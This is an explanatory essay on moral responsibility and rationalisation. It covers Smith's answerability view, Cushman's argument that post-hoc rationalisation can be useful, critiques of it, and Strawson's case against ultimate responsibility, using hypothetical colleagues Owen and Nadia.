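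One objection is that people who can invent reasons can also invent values. Owen may care about equal treatment only when someone asks him to explain himself. Doris can reply that a person's values show in what they work towards over a long time rather than in any single explanation. If Owen keeps belittling women after several such conversations, his talk of high standards was probably an excuse.

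May thinks the threat from defeaters is smaller than it looks. To show that people generally act for the wrong reasons, a sceptic needs influences that are both powerful and morally irrelevant, and May argues that few are both. Bystanders in a group often fail to help because they believe no help is needed. That belief may be unjustified, but whether help is needed is morally relevant. May also argues that a shopper's mood is relevant when helping is optional. This is less convincing, because shoppers who don't know that the smell has cheered them up can't take that into account. He concedes that racial bias is harder to defend in this way, and the same is presumably true of Owen's sexism.

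Angela Smith argues that people can be responsible for attitudes they neither chose nor control. If you forget a close friend's birthday, you did not decide to forget it, but your friend may still be hurt because forgetting suggests you don't care enough. Smith thinks people are answerable for an attitude when it reflects their judgement about what matters. So if Owen feels contempt for Nadia's work, she can ask him to justify it, even though he never chose to feel it.

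Some attitudes seem to conflict with what people judge. A man may know that house spiders are harmless and still be terrified of them, and Owen may sincerely believe, despite his contempt, that women are as competent as men. Smith could reply that judgements in her sense include tendencies to treat something as important or threatening, not only conscious beliefs. That makes Owen answerable for his contempt, but it also risks making the frightened man answerable for his phobia. Smith softens this by saying that a person can be answerable for an attitude without deserving much blame for it, for example if he grew up in a family where everyone shared it.

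### What invented reasons might be good for

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that the habit of inventing reasons for what we have already done is useful. In the cases he discusses, people first act, then think of beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and finally adopt them as their own. In an experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking that they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. The participants then came to like the supposedly chosen place more.

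Cushman argues that inventing reasons for an action afterwards can teach people something true, even when those reasons didn't cause the action. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which may contain useful information that they have never put into words. An infant who crawls to a steep drop pulls back by instinct, without a belief about falling. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has explained its movement falsely but gained a true belief. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction.

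He gives the example of a norm in Fiji, where pregnant women avoid certain kinds of seafood because of a taboo. Most of these foods are toxic and could harm the fetus, though many women follow the taboo without knowing this. A woman who decides that she avoids the seafood because it is dangerous may be wrong about her motive. But she can now work out that she shouldn't give it to a baby or a sick relative either, which the taboo doesn't cover.

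A person could invent a foolish reason just as easily. Cushman suggests that people pick among possible reasons roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. For someone who recoils from a snake, the rule is:

P(belief | recoil) ∝ P(recoil | belief) × P(belief)

After she notices herself recoiling, the probability of a belief is proportional to how likely she would be to recoil if she held it, multiplied by how probable it was beforehand. "Snakes bite" and "snakes shoot crossbows" would explain the recoil equally well. But if she had given the first a probability of one in ten and the second one in a million, she should still find biting 100,000 times more probable after recoiling.

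The theory would explain why people adopt the reasons they invent instead of only telling them to others. It also fits the finding that arguing for a reversed survey answer shifted people's later views. But Cushman accepts that people may also rationalise to make a good impression, and that they may persuade others better if they believe their own story. Some critics think rationalisation is useful mainly because it makes people more predictable, and therefore more attractive to work with. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how strong the evidence for rationalisation is.

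Another criticism is that a process can evolve because it is useful, even if it isn't right most of the time. It may work well for reacting to snakes but badly for deciding how to vote. Cushman allows that rationalisation will sometimes do harm and claims only that it is beneficial on average. But he measures the benefit by biological fitness, which isn't the same as moral truth. A norm of despising outsiders might have helped a group to survive. Someone who follows it and concludes that outsiders are dangerous has acquired a false belief that makes the norm look justified.

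Nadia snaps at Owen and then decides that he must be trying to undermine her. Her outburst may reflect years of small slights that she never consciously added up, in which case her conclusion could be worth taking seriously. But she may also have snapped because she slept badly. She can't tell which by examining the outburst alone, but she can check her conclusion against other evidence, such as whether Owen has recommended her for promotion.

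### Ultimate responsibility

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues, without relying on experiments, that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything they do. He reasons that people act as they do because of the way they are, including their character, desires and beliefs. To be ultimately responsible for an act, a person would have to be ultimately responsible for being that way. She would have to have chosen her character, but she would have made that choice because of an earlier character, for which she would also have to be responsible, and so on without end. Chance would not make her responsible either, because nobody is responsible for a random event.

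The sceptic's argument about automatic emotion would not apply to a woman who consciously weighed every reason before each judgement or decision and could report exactly what moved her. Strawson's argument still would, because she would not have chosen the standards by which she weighed those reasons. His case against responsibility would be the same even if every experiment had found that people know their own minds perfectly.

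Critics such as Fischer and Ravizza deny that a person must have created herself to be responsible. When we blame Owen, we want to know whether he could understand and respond to the reasons against humiliating Nadia, not whether he designed his own character from nothing. Strawson can agree that this ability is enough for many practical purposes, but he is concerned with a stronger kind of responsibility, the kind that could make it fair to reward some people in heaven and punish others in hell. He thinks many people, religious or not, believe they have it.

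Someone who accepts Strawson's argument can still distinguish Nadia's blush from her email. She would have blushed whatever she thought of Owen's remark a minute later, but she might have deleted the email if she had realised he was right.
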